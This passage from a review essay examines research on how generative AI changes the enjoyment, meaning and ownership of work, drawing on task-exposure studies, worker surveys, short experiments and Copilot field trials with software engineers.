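When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the comparison with human ratings alone, six of the seven differences held up, but the one for creativity did not. GPT-4o may give high creativity scores to tasks that merely sound creative. The human sample may also have been too small to show the gap, since the 202 workers gave only 620 ratings, between three and four per task. Either way, the claim that AI takes over creative work depends on the simulated ratings, while human ratings give some support to the results for happiness and freedom.

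#### Occupations in 2013 and 2023

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, made a similar comparison for whole occupations. They examined whether the more automatable of 417 occupations were also the less satisfying ones, using one estimate of automatability from 2013 and another from 2023. Their satisfaction data came from a survey of 2.7 million people by Payscale, a company that collects data on pay. For each occupation, they averaged the share of people satisfied with their job and the share who thought their work made the world a better place, so the score mixes job satisfaction with meaningful work.

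With the 2013 estimates, an occupation certain to be automated scored about 17 percentage points lower than one with no chance of it, and automatability accounted for 27% of the differences between occupations. With the 2023 estimates, an occupation made up entirely of exposed tasks scored about five points higher than one with none, but exposure accounted for only 1% of the differences. It is therefore safer to conclude that the earlier link has disappeared than that it has reversed.

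Only the estimates of automation changed over those ten years. O'Neill and colleagues used the same Payscale survey answers, collected between 2013 and 2015, in both comparisons, so the shift doesn't show that anyone's job became more or less satisfying. The two estimates also measure different things. The older one, by Frey and Osborne, is the probability that computers could take over an occupation. The newer one, by Eloundou and colleagues, is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model, with suitable software around it, could help a person finish in half the time without loss of quality. Some of the shift must come from language models being good at writing, programming and analysis, which are common in well-liked jobs. Some of it probably comes from measuring whether AI could speed up parts of a job instead of whether a computer could do the job, and the data can't separate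 the two.

O'Neill and colleagues list teachers and therapists among the satisfying occupations under threat, but Ranjit and colleagues give counselling students as an example of a less exposed task. A teacher's job contains both more and less exposed tasks. AI might halve the time it takes to write a worksheet but be no help in a conversation with a pupil whose parents are divorcing. If AI took over the worksheets and left teachers the conversations, many teachers would call that an improvement, though the occupation's exposure score would be just as high.

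### Which tasks people would hand over

Measures of exposure leave out what workers want. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 American occupations about 844 computer-based tasks, also from O\*NET, between January and May 2025. The main question was how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, workers had to consider how much they enjoyed the task and whether they worried about losing their job.

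The survey's best-known figure, 46%, is the share of tasks for which the average answer was above 3, meaning that the people who do them wanted AI to take over more than moderately. It is easy to misread as the share of workers who want automation. Few tasks had strong average answers in either direction, with 7% scoring 4 or higher and 6% scoring 2 or lower.

People who wanted a task automated at least moderately could give several reasons. The most common, given in 69% of cases, was that automation would free up time for high-value work. People called the task repetitive in about 47% of cases and stressful in about 26%. Many of them therefore wanted to swap the task for more valuable work, and would presumably be disappointed if the freed time went to something else they disliked.

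The more people enjoyed a task, the less they wanted AI to do it, but the link was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.28 (−1 would be an exactly reversed order). Worry about losing one's job was linked almost as strongly to wanting AI less, at −0.22. In the arts, design and media sector, people's desire for AI to take over was more than moderate for only 17% of tasks. One participant there was happy for AI to make the workflow less repetitive and tedious, but added, "No content creation".

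Other things matter besides enjoyment, especially trust. When Shao and colleagues asked people how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fear or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable enough, 23% feared for their jobs, and 16% thought that it lacked human qualities. Doubts about accuracy should shrink as AI improves, but people who keep a task because they love it don't have that reason to change their minds.

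In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) measured pointlessness instead of enjoyment, using the same 202 workers and 171 tasks as Ranjit and colleagues. They applied the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", jobs that even the people who hold them consider worthless, to individual tasks. Workers rated five statements, including "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change", and their answers correlated closely enough to combine into a single score.

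When that score was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between tasks), people's wish to have AI do the task was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale. They also thought AI would need less of their help with such tasks. For example, processing loan applications scored high and planning fundraising events scored low. Feelings also varied within one job, as with a nurse who found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but saw less meaning in recording vital signs.

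Ghia and colleagues note that a task can feel pointless and still matter, as a lot of compliance work does. A pointless task also isn't necessarily dull, since someone might enjoy polishing slides that nobody will read. And since each person answered all the questions in one sitting, a bad month at work could make them both see a task as pointless and want to be rid of it.

Together, the two analyses of this sample are a little discouraging. Workers most want to hand over the tasks they find pointless, but in the larger simulated dataset, the tasks exposed to AI were no more pointless than the others. If patents are a fair measure of what AI can do, workers' wishes do little to predict it.

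#### Programmers, tests and bugs

Programmers showed similar preferences when Sergeyuk and colleagues surveyed 481 of them about five activities: writing new features, writing tests, sorting bug reports, refactoring, and writing text such as documentation. In its summary of the survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) reports that respondents enjoyed writing new features most and were least willing to delegate it. They enjoyed writing tests and text least, and wanted most to delegate them. JetBrains Research (2025), where the survey team works, is part of a company that makes programming tools. It reports that the respondents came from 71 countries and that almost half had more than ten years' experience.

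Within each of the five activities, programmers who enjoyed the work more tended to be less willing to delegate it, and the correlation was statistically significant for four of them. For example, a programmer who likes writing tests tends to be less willing to give them up than a colleague who doesn't. A company that automates testing for everyone because most developers dislike it will take away work that a minority enjoy.

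In an earlier study that Mali and colleagues cite, developers rated finding and fixing bugs as more satisfying than their work in general, and wanted to stay involved when software does the repairs. This may surprise outsiders, since bug fixing sounds like the drudgery of cleaning up someone else's mistakes. Developers may enjoy it because a bug is a puzzle with a clear goal and quick feedback, which are conditions for flow.

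Debugging can also be unpleasant, though. Mali and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 developers in which being stuck on a problem was among the most frequent causes of unhappiness. The two findings are compatible if debugging consists of hours of frustration followed by a few minutes of triumph. An AI model that finds the bug at once removes both, and developers may disagree about whether that is an improvement. Sorting bug reports, which Sergeyuk and colleagues asked about, is a different task that involves paperwork but no puzzle-solving. Anyone rating "dealing with bugs" from a one-line description, as GPT-4o had to do with its 10,131 tasks, could easily miss these differences.

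### Who chooses, and how good the AI is

These surveys asked people what they would like. But Ranjit and colleagues point out that at work, managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks to automate and how far, often under pressure to improve efficiency. How much this matters depends on how good the AI is. The engineer's ratings from the earlier examples, which were 2 for dull tasks, 7 for building, 8 for design and 4 for checking, can illustrate this.

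Suppose AI can take over ten hours of her work each week. She has to check its output, and she spends any time left on design. The table gives her total fulfilment from those ten hours.

| Task that AI could take | She does it by hand | AI does it, 2 h checking | AI does it, 6 h checking | AI does it, 10 h checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull tasks | 20 | 72 | 56 | 40 |
| Building | 70 | 72 | 56 | 40 |

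As before, she gains from delegating the dull tasks even if checking takes all ten hours, but she gains from delegating the building only if checking takes less than two and a half. An employer who looks only at hours saved would want her to delegate either one whenever checking takes less than ten. They therefore agree about the dull tasks but disagree about the building when checking takes between two and a half and ten hours. In that range, whether she delegates the building depends on who decides.

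Surveys of what workers want automated fit the engineer's perspective, and exposure studies are closer to the employer's. Neither describes what happens in a particular office. An engineer who picks her own tools and sets her own pace will probably have AI write the tests and write the features herself. If her employer sets a target for how much code AI should write, AI may write the features too, since they contain a lot of code. Employers can even have a motive to automate a task because people enjoy it, as in Gans's model of the worker who won't stop building.

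Better AI settles the disagreement only if the engineer has enjoyable work to fill the time it saves. If checking the building takes only an hour, even she prefers to hand it over and spend the other nine hours on design. This assumes that there are nine more hours of equally enjoyable design to do and that AI can't also do the design. Once AI is good at design too, the freed time goes to something else, and she may find that she has handed over both tasks she liked.

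AI also becomes harder to refuse as it improves. An engineer who insists on writing features by hand loses nothing while AI models write bad ones. Once her colleagues can use AI to deliver in an afternoon a feature that takes her a week, she is still free in theory to write it by hand, but may not be able to keep doing so in practice. Shao and colleagues asked people how much they *wanted* AI to do a task, which is a good way to learn their preferences but a poor way to predict what they will do under a deadline.

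There is only weak evidence that companies are building AI for the tasks that workers want to lose. Shao and colleagues had 52 AI researchers and practitioners rate how well AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) could already do each task. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with workers' wishes. The ratings are out of date because they describe the agents of early 2025, but later progress hasn't obviously favoured the tasks that people dislike. Shao and colleagues also matched tasks to start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, and found no significant difference in the number of companies between the tasks that workers wanted automated and those they didn't.

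The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, around the end of 2024. That figure is hard to interpret because some of those occupations may employ few people.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, found a similar mismatch in the standard test questions that developers use to measure language models. They compared the kinds of work each question relates to with the kinds that people in Shao and colleagues' survey wanted AI to do or help with. The questions very rarely matched, especially those on mathematics. This would matter if AI companies improve whatever the tests measure, as Haupt and colleagues assume. However, their sample consists of multiple-choice tests, and workers' wishes are only one reason to want better AI, since AI that is better at mathematics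 might be useful even to people who never asked for it.

Workers and employers can also agree to divide a task between a person and AI. In 47 of the 104 occupations that Shao and colleagues studied, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. They tended to want more involvement than the experts thought necessary, and the experts judged that AI could do most of a computer programmer's tasks without human help.

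Ranjit and colleagues suggest designing the software so that people and AI share the work. A designer would have to make a rough sketch before the AI offered anything, and could tick a box marked "I want to do this part myself". That might let people keep the part of a task they enjoy. A single exposure score for the whole task can't distinguish that part from the rest. The box would work only if the designer's manager accepted that the job would take longer.

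## Experiments on how work feels with and without AI

In the earlier examples, the engineer rated building 7 and checking 4 whether or not she had AI. Researchers can test whether such ratings stay the same by randomly assigning people to do a task with or without AI and asking how it felt. These experiments mostly find that people enjoy a task more when AI does much of it. But in some of them, people responded less positively when asked about the next task, which they did without AI, or about whether the result felt like their own work.

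### Enjoyment during the task

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release or a delicate email, in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The participants were managers, marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts and human resources staff. Between the tasks, half of them signed up for ChatGPT and learned that they could use it for the second one. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a document editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for a service.

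People in the ChatGPT group finished the second task in 17 minutes on average instead of 27. They also got higher grades from evaluators in their own occupations and reported 0.47 standard deviations more "job satisfaction". If the answers followed a bell curve, the average person in the ChatGPT group was more satisfied than about 68% of the other group. However, participants rated how much they had enjoyed the task, on a scale from 1 to 10, and not how they felt about their jobs.

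In an earlier working paper, Noy and Zhang (2023) explained that ChatGPT could make the task more pleasant by taking over the tedious parts or letting people finish sooner, or less pleasant by taking over the fun parts. Without it, people spent about half their time on a rough draft and a quarter each on brainstorming and editing. With it, the share of time spent drafting fell by more than half and the share spent editing more than doubled.

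However, a third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting ChatGPT's first answer unchanged. Those who said they had edited the text worked on it for an average of only 3.3 minutes after pasting it in, and people who worked on it longer didn't get better grades. So a lot of them were enjoying a task that ChatGPT had mostly done for them.

The experiment probably made using ChatGPT more enjoyable than it would be at work. Noy and Zhang paid for the finished task, plus a bonus for quality, so anyone who finished ten minutes early earned at least as much for less time. An employee who finishes early usually gets something else to do. Novelty may also have helped, since 68% of the ChatGPT group had never used it before, and many participants commented that they enjoyed discovering it.

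People in the ChatGPT group also became more worried, excited and optimistic about AI, but these differences had disappeared when Noy and Zhang asked again after two weeks and two months. The enjoyment may also have been partly a first reaction. Still, after two months, 42% of the ChatGPT group had used the tool in their job in the past week, compared with 27% of the other group.

#### A day at Procter & Gamble

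*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) studied a longer and more realistic task. In mid-2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units, knowing that the heads of those units would see the best proposals. The experiment randomly assigned each person to work alone or with a colleague from another function, and with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Before and after the task, participants rated their enthusiasm, energy, excitement, anxiety, frustration and distress from 1 to 7.

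Compared with people who worked alone without AI, people who worked alone with AI had a 0.46 standard deviation larger improvement in positive emotions. The improvement was 0.27 larger for pairs without AI and 0.64 larger for pairs with AI. Negative emotions fell by about 0.23 standard deviations more with AI, both for individuals and for pairs. An AI tool therefore improved the mood of someone working alone at least as much as a colleague did, although most of the colleagues hardly knew each other and met only on a video call.

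An article in Fortune (2025) misreported the first figure as a 46% increase in positive emotions. The figure is in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.46 means roughly that the average person with AI had a larger increase in positive emotions than two thirds of the people who worked alone without it. The groups also overlapped a great deal. A person's group accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how positive emotions changed, and less than 1% for negative emotions.

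The comparison may make AI look slightly better than it is. The employees had signed up for a company programme to learn about generative AI, and about half of them then spent the day without it. They didn't know that others were getting a different version of the workshop, but they could easily have been disappointed. People gave their first mood rating after the random assignment, so it would have captured any immediate disappointment, but not disappointment that grew during the day.

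People with AI were also 9 percentage points less likely to expect their solution to rank in the top 10%, even though evaluators gave those solutions higher scores. Their excitement probably didn't come from pride in the result. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the emotions as immediate reactions, which may not resemble how people feel after working with AI for months.

### Going back to work by hand

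Most jobs still include tasks that people do without AI, and using AI beforehand could change how those tasks feel. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with more than 3,500 people, published in *Scientific Reports*. Participants did two different work tasks in a row, such as writing a Facebook post and drafting an email. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and worked alone on the second, while others worked alone on both.

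Wu and colleagues reported in *Harvard Business Review* that when people went from using ChatGPT to working alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, averaged across the studies. Both measures stayed about the same for people who worked alone throughout. *Fortune* repeated the two figures in 2025, and people now often cite them to argue that AI makes work duller.

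The figures describe changes in motivation and boredom between two short tasks, not how people felt while using ChatGPT or in their jobs. Each percentage is relative to the starting score, so the same change looks larger when the score starts low. For example, on a scale from 1 to 7, a fall in motivation from 5 to 4.45 is 11%, and a rise in boredom from 2.5 to 3 is 20%. Boredom moves slightly less than motivation here, but its percentage is almost twice as large.

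A fall between two ratings is also ambiguous, because the second task may have felt unusually dull or ChatGPT may have made the first one unusually engaging. In the latter case, people might feel the same about the second task as they would have without ChatGPT, and the 11% fall would reflect only the loss of that extra engagement. Distinguishing the two explanations requires comparing these people's feelings about the second task with those of people who never had AI.

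Wu and colleagues also asked about sense of control, the feeling of being the main agent of one's work. Using ChatGPT lowered it, and going back to working alone restored it. Motivation therefore fell as control returned. This fits poorly with a simple reading of the job characteristics model, in which more autonomy should mean more motivation, though the model describes whole jobs rather than changes over a quarter of an hour.

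Their explanation is that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often what make it stimulating. But if that fully explained the results, people should have been most bored during the first task, when ChatGPT was doing the stimulating part, and less bored once they did that part themselves again. The results fit better with a contrast effect, in which people judge a task partly by comparison with the one before. Writing an email from scratch feels slower than usual right after watching ChatGPT write one in seconds.

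#### Copying and pasting

A later experiment by Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) assigned 269 professionals in human resources, communications and management to one of three ways of doing a writing task from their own field. Some wrote without AI. Some copied and pasted what AI produced, which Lee and colleagues call passive use. The rest used AI collaboratively, writing a draft first and then refining it with AI, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*. Everyone then did a second writing task without AI. Yin says in Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* that the whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes.

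After the first task, people who had copied and pasted reported up to 29% more enjoyment and satisfaction with the outcome than people who had written by hand. But they reported nearly 20% less psychological ownership, the feeling that the text was their own. Their sense that the work was meaningful and their confidence that they could do it without AI were both nearly 10% lower. An experiment that measured only enjoyment, like Noy and Zhang's, would have shown a clear improvement.

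After the second task, the people who had copied and pasted AI text were 21% less satisfied with the outcome than people who had written without AI both times. Losing a pleasant tool can't explain why they were less satisfied than people who never had it. Their sense of meaning and their confidence were also still lower. Penn State does not list ownership among the lasting declines, plausibly because these participants had written the second text themselves.

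The contrast could work in several ways, which the experiment can't separate. People may have found writing by hand more tiresome after seeing how little effort the task could take. They may have liked their own text less after comparing it with the AI's polished text. Yin suggests that people also feel unneeded after seeing that AI can do the task, which is the loss that Gans's model of replaceable workers predicts.

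Lack of practice could also explain the dissatisfaction. People who pasted the first text missed the practice that the others got by writing it by hand, so their second texts may have been worse. A researcher could test this by adding a group that rested or did something unrelated during the first task. If that group was just as dissatisfied with the text it wrote in the second task, the cause would be lack of practice and not AI.

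### Who decides what the text says

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people who used AI collaboratively were about as attached to their work as people who wrote without AI, and their satisfaction dropped less on the second task than that of people who had copied and pasted. In the abstract, Lee and colleagues present collaborative use as a way to get the benefits of AI without the psychological downsides.

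That may be too optimistic. The experiment split 269 people into three groups of around 90, and an experiment of that size will often miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so collaborative use could have moderate negative effects that didn't show up. Also, somebody who writes a complete draft before turning to AI has already done most of the task by hand, so it isn't surprising that the result feels like their own. A finding that people could hand over a large part of the task and still feel that way would be more useful.

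Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, come closer to testing that. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. They randomly assigned each student to one of three designs for the ChatGPT story. In Human Confirmation, ChatGPT came up with the idea, then outlined, drafted and edited the story. The student could only approve or reject the results and was told not to add ideas. In Human Creativity, the student came up with the idea and the outline, then approved or rejected ChatGPT's drafting and editing. In Copilot (unrelated to the coding assistant), the student and ChatGPT worked together from start to finish.

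Students in the Human Confirmation group were the least satisfied with both the writing process and ChatGPT's help, even though they credited it with more of the story than the other groups did. Their average rating of whether the process was flexible enough to achieve what they wanted fell from 5.10 out of 7 on the first day to 4.31 on the second. Neither of the other groups showed a comparable fall.

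The statistical evidence for this is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Hosanagar and Ahn's main method compares how much each student changed between the two days, which accounts for some students being easier to please than others. The differences it found between Human Confirmation and the other designs were in the expected direction but not statistically significant, so the loss is probable but not proven. Overall satisfaction with the process did not improve in Human Confirmation, and the rating for flexibility fell most clearly.

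The essays that the students wrote afterwards support it. A language model sorted the essays by theme, and a person checked a fifth of them. Students in Human Confirmation expressed less pride in their stories and less sense of partnership with ChatGPT, and the difference in partnership remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of themes tested. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". But the students in this group mostly differed in expressing fewer positive feelings, and they didn't complain much more than the others about losing authorship or their personal voice.

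The students in the Human Creativity group were about as satisfied as the Copilot group, even though ChatGPT wrote and edited their text. One complained that the draft "just didn't have my voice", but another valued having shaped the story from the start. These students planned the story and left the prose to ChatGPT, while the collaborative users in Lee and colleagues' experiment wrote a draft and left the polishing to AI. In both cases the person decided what the text would say. This suggests that a feature could still feel like an engineer's own if she designed it and AI wrote the code, though these experiments didn't test that.

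#### What makes work feel like one's own

Other experiments suggest that how much a person puts in also matters. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) starts from the idea that a detailed prompt takes time and thought, and puts more of the writer into the text. Longer prompts restored some of the writers' sense of ownership. Hosanagar and Ahn make a similar connection to the IKEA effect, the tendency to value things more after helping to make them.

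People can also feel less ownership of work when they haven't used AI themselves. In an experiment described by researchers writing for Brookings, participants who hadn't worked with an AI system judged identical slogans more harshly when a label attributed them to AI. They also found the task slightly less meaningful and, more noticeably, put less effort into it. An engineer who joins a project and learns that AI wrote most of the code might care less about it for the same reason, even if the code is good.

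*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli et al., 2026), a conference poster, reports that using AI for a task reduced the sense of meaning and ownership among 408 participants. The loss was greater among people who already disliked their work than among those who were very satisfied with their jobs. That is a little surprising, because one might expect people who dislike their work to have less attachment to lose. Perhaps satisfied people have other sources of meaning in their jobs, so one AI-written email makes little difference. The study randomly assigned who used AI, but not who liked their job, so something else about the satisfied people might explain the difference.

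Feeling less ownership isn't always a loss, and many people would be glad not to feel that a compliance form is their own work. Hosanagar and Ahn think that having people only approve AI output may suit routine tasks that give no personal satisfaction. People are keen to hand over pointless and repetitive tasks, so it would be odd to make them write the first draft by hand to protect their sense of authorship.

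#### Whether passive use saves time

Hosanagar and Ahn found no significant difference in completion time between the three designs. If that holds in general, an employer saves no time by reducing people to approving AI's output. People could keep the planning and everybody would be better off, which would mostly remove the conflict described earlier between an employer who counts hours and an engineer who wants to keep the work of building.

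This finding probably doesn't hold in general. The students reported their own times in a 105-minute session, and they used a model that struggled to keep a story consistent. Approving its output took a while because it needed several attempts. A better model might produce an acceptable story at the first request. A student who only approves the story could then finish in minutes, while one who plans it would still need time to think. Better AI may therefore increase the pressure to only approve its output, which is the least satisfying way of using it.

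### From one session to a working week

Each of these experiments covers only part of a possible pattern in which AI makes work more pleasant at first and then less so.

| Experiment | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Enjoyment up by 0.47 standard deviations | Not measured |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | Positive emotions up by 0.46 standard deviations for people working alone | Not measured |
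| Wu and colleagues | Sense of control down | Control restored; motivation down 11%, boredom up 20% |
| Lee and colleagues, copying | Enjoyment and outcome satisfaction up by up to 29%; ownership down nearly 20% | Outcome satisfaction 21% lower than for people who never had AI |
| Hosanagar and Ahn, approving only | Less satisfaction than in the other AI designs | Not measured |

Three of the experiments found more enjoyment or better mood with AI. Hosanagar and Ahn found no immediate benefit when people only approved AI's output, possibly because of the kind of task. Most people are happy to hand off a work email, but a short story is closer to something they would choose to write. The students also had nearly two hours to notice that ChatGPT 3.5's stories were flat, while Lee and colleagues' participants pasted in a competent text and moved on. The evidence on what happens afterwards comes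 from only two groups of researchers, and both studied the very next task.

How much a contrast effect matters depends on how long it lasts and how much manual work is left. Suppose the engineer rates every hour of an eight-hour day 5 without AI, for a total of 40. AI raises the hours it helps with to 7, but the contrast lowers all the remaining hours to 4. If AI helps with two hours, the total falls to 2 × 7 + 6 × 4 = 38. If it helps with four, the total rises to 44. With these numbers, AI improves her day only if it helps with more than a third of it. With less help, the contrast lowers too many hours for the few improved ones to make up the loss.

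If the contrast wears off after half an hour, though, the loss is trivial. People may also get used to switching, as they do with other tools, but none of the five experiments followed people through enough switches to find out.

Novelty could distort the results in both directions. New tools are fun, so people probably enjoy AI more at first than they would in the hundredth session. But seeing AI do one's work can also be a shock at first, which might partly explain the loss of confidence that Lee and colleagues measured. Procter & Gamble's employees had used ChatGPT only moderately before the workshop, and those who came away expecting to use AI more also reported a better mood. A good experience may have made them keener on AI, or they may have enjoyed the workshop more because they were already keen. Long-run trials with developers are better evidence of what happens once the novelty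 wears off.

A bigger gap is that these experiments involved almost none of the checking work that worried Bainbridge. Noy and Zhang chose tasks that needed no precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, and participants hardly checked anything. Lee and colleagues told one group to copy and paste. Hosanagar and Ahn's students did have to judge the text, but a mistake in a short story does little harm. An engineer who pastes in code and is responsible for it afterwards has a less pleasant experience than a marketer who pastes in a press release and collects a bonus. These experiments therefore probably overstate how enjoyable it is to delegate work that somebody has to check carefully.

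Most of the experiments also used old AI models. Noy and Zhang, and Hosanagar and Ahn, used versions of GPT-3.5, and Procter & Gamble's tool ran on GPT-4. Hosanagar and Ahn argue that their findings on satisfaction should outlast those models, because the wish to exercise judgement and feel ownership doesn't depend on how good the AI is. That seems right about the wish, but the quality of the stories was part of what annoyed their students, and a better model would remove that complaint. It might also strengthen the contrast with unaided work, since a person's own draft looks worse next to a better one. As AI takes on more of the tasks in a job, people will go back to working by hand less often, so how they feel after weeks of passive use will matter more than how they feel after switching back.

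Finally, the researchers changed one task and left the rest of the participants' jobs alone. The ten minutes that ChatGPT saved in Noy and Zhang's experiment went to whatever people did after closing the survey. At work, somebody decides how to use that time, and in the fulfilment formula that decision can matter more than how the task itself feels. In several of the experiments, participants also had no say in how they used AI. An engineer who can choose when to use AI, giving it a tedious email but writing an interesting design document herself, may avoid much of the loss that Lee and colleagues found, while a colleague whose manager expects AI to write both may not.

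## Field trials and observation in technology companies

Several groups of researchers have followed engineers who work with AI for weeks or months to see how they use the time it saves. Participants in the experiments did not have to find a use for the ten minutes that ChatGPT saved them. In the largest of these workplace studies, programmers who got an AI assistant shifted from managing projects to writing code, which open-source developers generally prefer. At a technology company where everyone had AI, people filled the time with extra work they chose themselves. They enjoyed it in the moment, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back.

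### More coding and less project management

Anyone can read and reuse the code of open-source software. Its maintainers write code, but they also manage the project by answering bug reports, reviewing changes that strangers propose and planning future work. This management work grows as a project becomes more popular.

Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied how this mix of tasks changed when maintainers got GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code as a programmer typed. GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects, opened Copilot to the public in June 2022 for $10 a month but gave it free to the maintainers of popular projects. GitHub chose these maintainers using an unpublished internal ranking and cut-off.

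Maintainers just inside and just outside the cut-off should be very similar, except that one group got Copilot for free. If their behaviour differs sharply at the cut-off, Copilot is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It fails if people can move themselves across the cut-off, but maintainers could only guess how the ranking worked, and Hoffmann and colleagues found no unusual cluster of maintainers just inside it.

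Coding made up about 49% of the activity of maintainers just inside the cut-off, 5.4 percentage points more than for those just outside it (about 44%). Project management made up about 30%, 10 points less than for those just outside (about 40%). The other 4.6 points must have gone to activity that was neither coding nor project management.

Much of the change was a move towards working alone. Maintainers with free access added more code directly to projects and started more projects of their own. They proposed fewer changes to other people's projects, asked for fewer reviews and reviewed less of other people's code. They also engaged with about 15 more projects that were new to them and about 22% more new programming languages. The shift from project management to coding was larger among maintainers with less experience on GitHub and fewer followers.

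In the job characteristics model, this looks like a gain in skill variety and autonomy. But maintainers with free access worked with 17 fewer people, compared with a norm of about 22. Hoffmann and colleagues mostly treat collaboration as friction that AI removes, though someone who maintains a project partly for the companionship might disagree.

The estimated effects are too large to accept as they stand. In the first year, free access raised the share of maintainers who had ever used Copilot by only about six percentage points, from 10% to 16%. If only these extra users changed their behaviour, each would have had to cut project management by about 160 percentage points to lower the average by ten, which is impossible. Hoffmann and colleagues note that their records miss people who got Copilot through an employer, and a maintainer who uses Copilot might also save work for others on the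 same project. But something other than Copilot may differ at the cut-off. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because Hoffmann and colleagues also found it with two methods that don't rely on the cut-off.

They also counted actions on GitHub rather than hours. Closing a bug report can take one click and reviewing a large change an afternoon, so the share of each kind of action could change a lot while the maintainer's use of time changes only a little. They couldn't see private projects either, although about 45% of Copilot use fell in weeks when the person had no public activity.

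The shift peaked in the third quarter after the launch, when coding was up by about 10% and project management down by about 27% relative to the comparison group. It then settled at about 2.5% more coding and 8% less project management. Hoffmann and colleagues link the decline to GitHub rechecking eligibility after a year, and GitHub's *Inside the research* reports that the effects were strongest in the first year. Another likely reason is that maintainers without free Copilot had other AI tools by then.

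The study didn't measure feelings, so the conclusion that maintainers were happier also relies on surveys in which they say they prefer coding. That inference is reasonable for people who mostly choose their own work. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), a brief on the study, predicts similar effects in other occupations, and the results were similar for maintainers who used a company email address. But those maintainers were still well-known developers working on popular projects. An employee with a backlog and a manager may have much less say over how to use the time saved.

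### Three weeks of diaries

In *Dear Diary* (2024), Butler, Suh and colleagues asked employees directly how they felt. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft. In summer 2023 they recruited engineers at a large software company where Copilot was available but not yet widely used. They randomly assigned engineers who hadn't used Copilot regularly either to start using it or to hold off for three weeks, while a third group of existing users carried on as before. Everyone got a short diary to fill in each day and answered the same questions about AI and their work before and after the trial.

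After engineers started using Copilot, their average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and they found the tools more useful. But their trust in the tools and how they felt at work didn't change significantly.

So the engineers enjoyed the tool more, but their job didn't feel noticeably different. This may be partly because there wasn't much room for improvement. When the study began, engineers rated how fulfilled they felt at 3.98 out of 5 on average, and 94% believed their work mattered. The tool also affected only part of the job. People in the two Copilot groups reported using AI in 56% of their diaries, and on other days they were in meetings, planning or writing in a language that Copilot handled badly.

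Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers spent only 21% of their time coding. If Copilot raised developers' ratings of every coding hour from 6 to 7 and didn't change their ratings of other hours, their average rating would rise by about 0.2, which a survey of a few dozen people would almost certainly not detect.

The engineers were more positive when they described their experience in their own words. When Butler and colleagues asked how AI tools had affected their feelings about their work, engineers reported no change, or none yet, in 38% of the 88 answers. Among the rest, the most common change was more satisfaction or feeling good, followed by less boredom, because Copilot wrote much of the boilerplate, or repetitive standard code. One engineer was "more excited to code than ever before". Some felt more secure after seeing what Copilot got wrong, while others expected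 their company to need fewer engineers.

These answers don't necessarily contradict the ratings. Asking people how AI has affected their feelings invites them to name an effect, while the rating questions were about work in general. The ratings are probably better evidence of whether the job felt different, and the comments are probably better evidence of which parts did. According to the abstract, 84% of participants reported positive changes in their daily work, but in the body of the paper, 84% is the share of coded comments, and one person could make several.

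Engineers who used Copilot became more confident that they had a unique set of technical skills, but engineers in the control group, who held off using it, became just as confident. Working with a fallible AI therefore does not seem to explain the change. Butler and colleagues suggest that engineers in both groups were following the news about AI and noticing what it could not do.

The trial's weakest point is its final sample. Of 10,000 engineers on the invitation list, 228 entered the study and 106 were in the final comparison. Of those, 35 had newly started using Copilot and 29 had not used it. Butler and colleagues excluded people who hadn't followed their instructions, including those who got Copilot and never used it. Some of them probably had a low opinion of it, so excluding them makes the average user look more enthusiastic. The company's records of coding time, email time and completed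 work showed no significant differences, but with groups this small and only three weeks of data, that doesn't rule out a modest effect.

In the diaries, one engineer described being thrilled when Copilot produced a whole function, then discovering that many of the names in it were slightly wrong. The excitement gave way to "a sigh". The engineer found such mistakes harder to spot in finished code than while writing code.

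### Prompting, waiting and checking

In an early study, Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers spent 22.4% of session time verifying Copilot's suggestions, even though it only completed a few lines at a time. The twelve activities they identified as part of using such an assistant together filled more than half of the programmers' time, according to *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026). These figures are for an old tool, so they don't show how much time people spend checking now.

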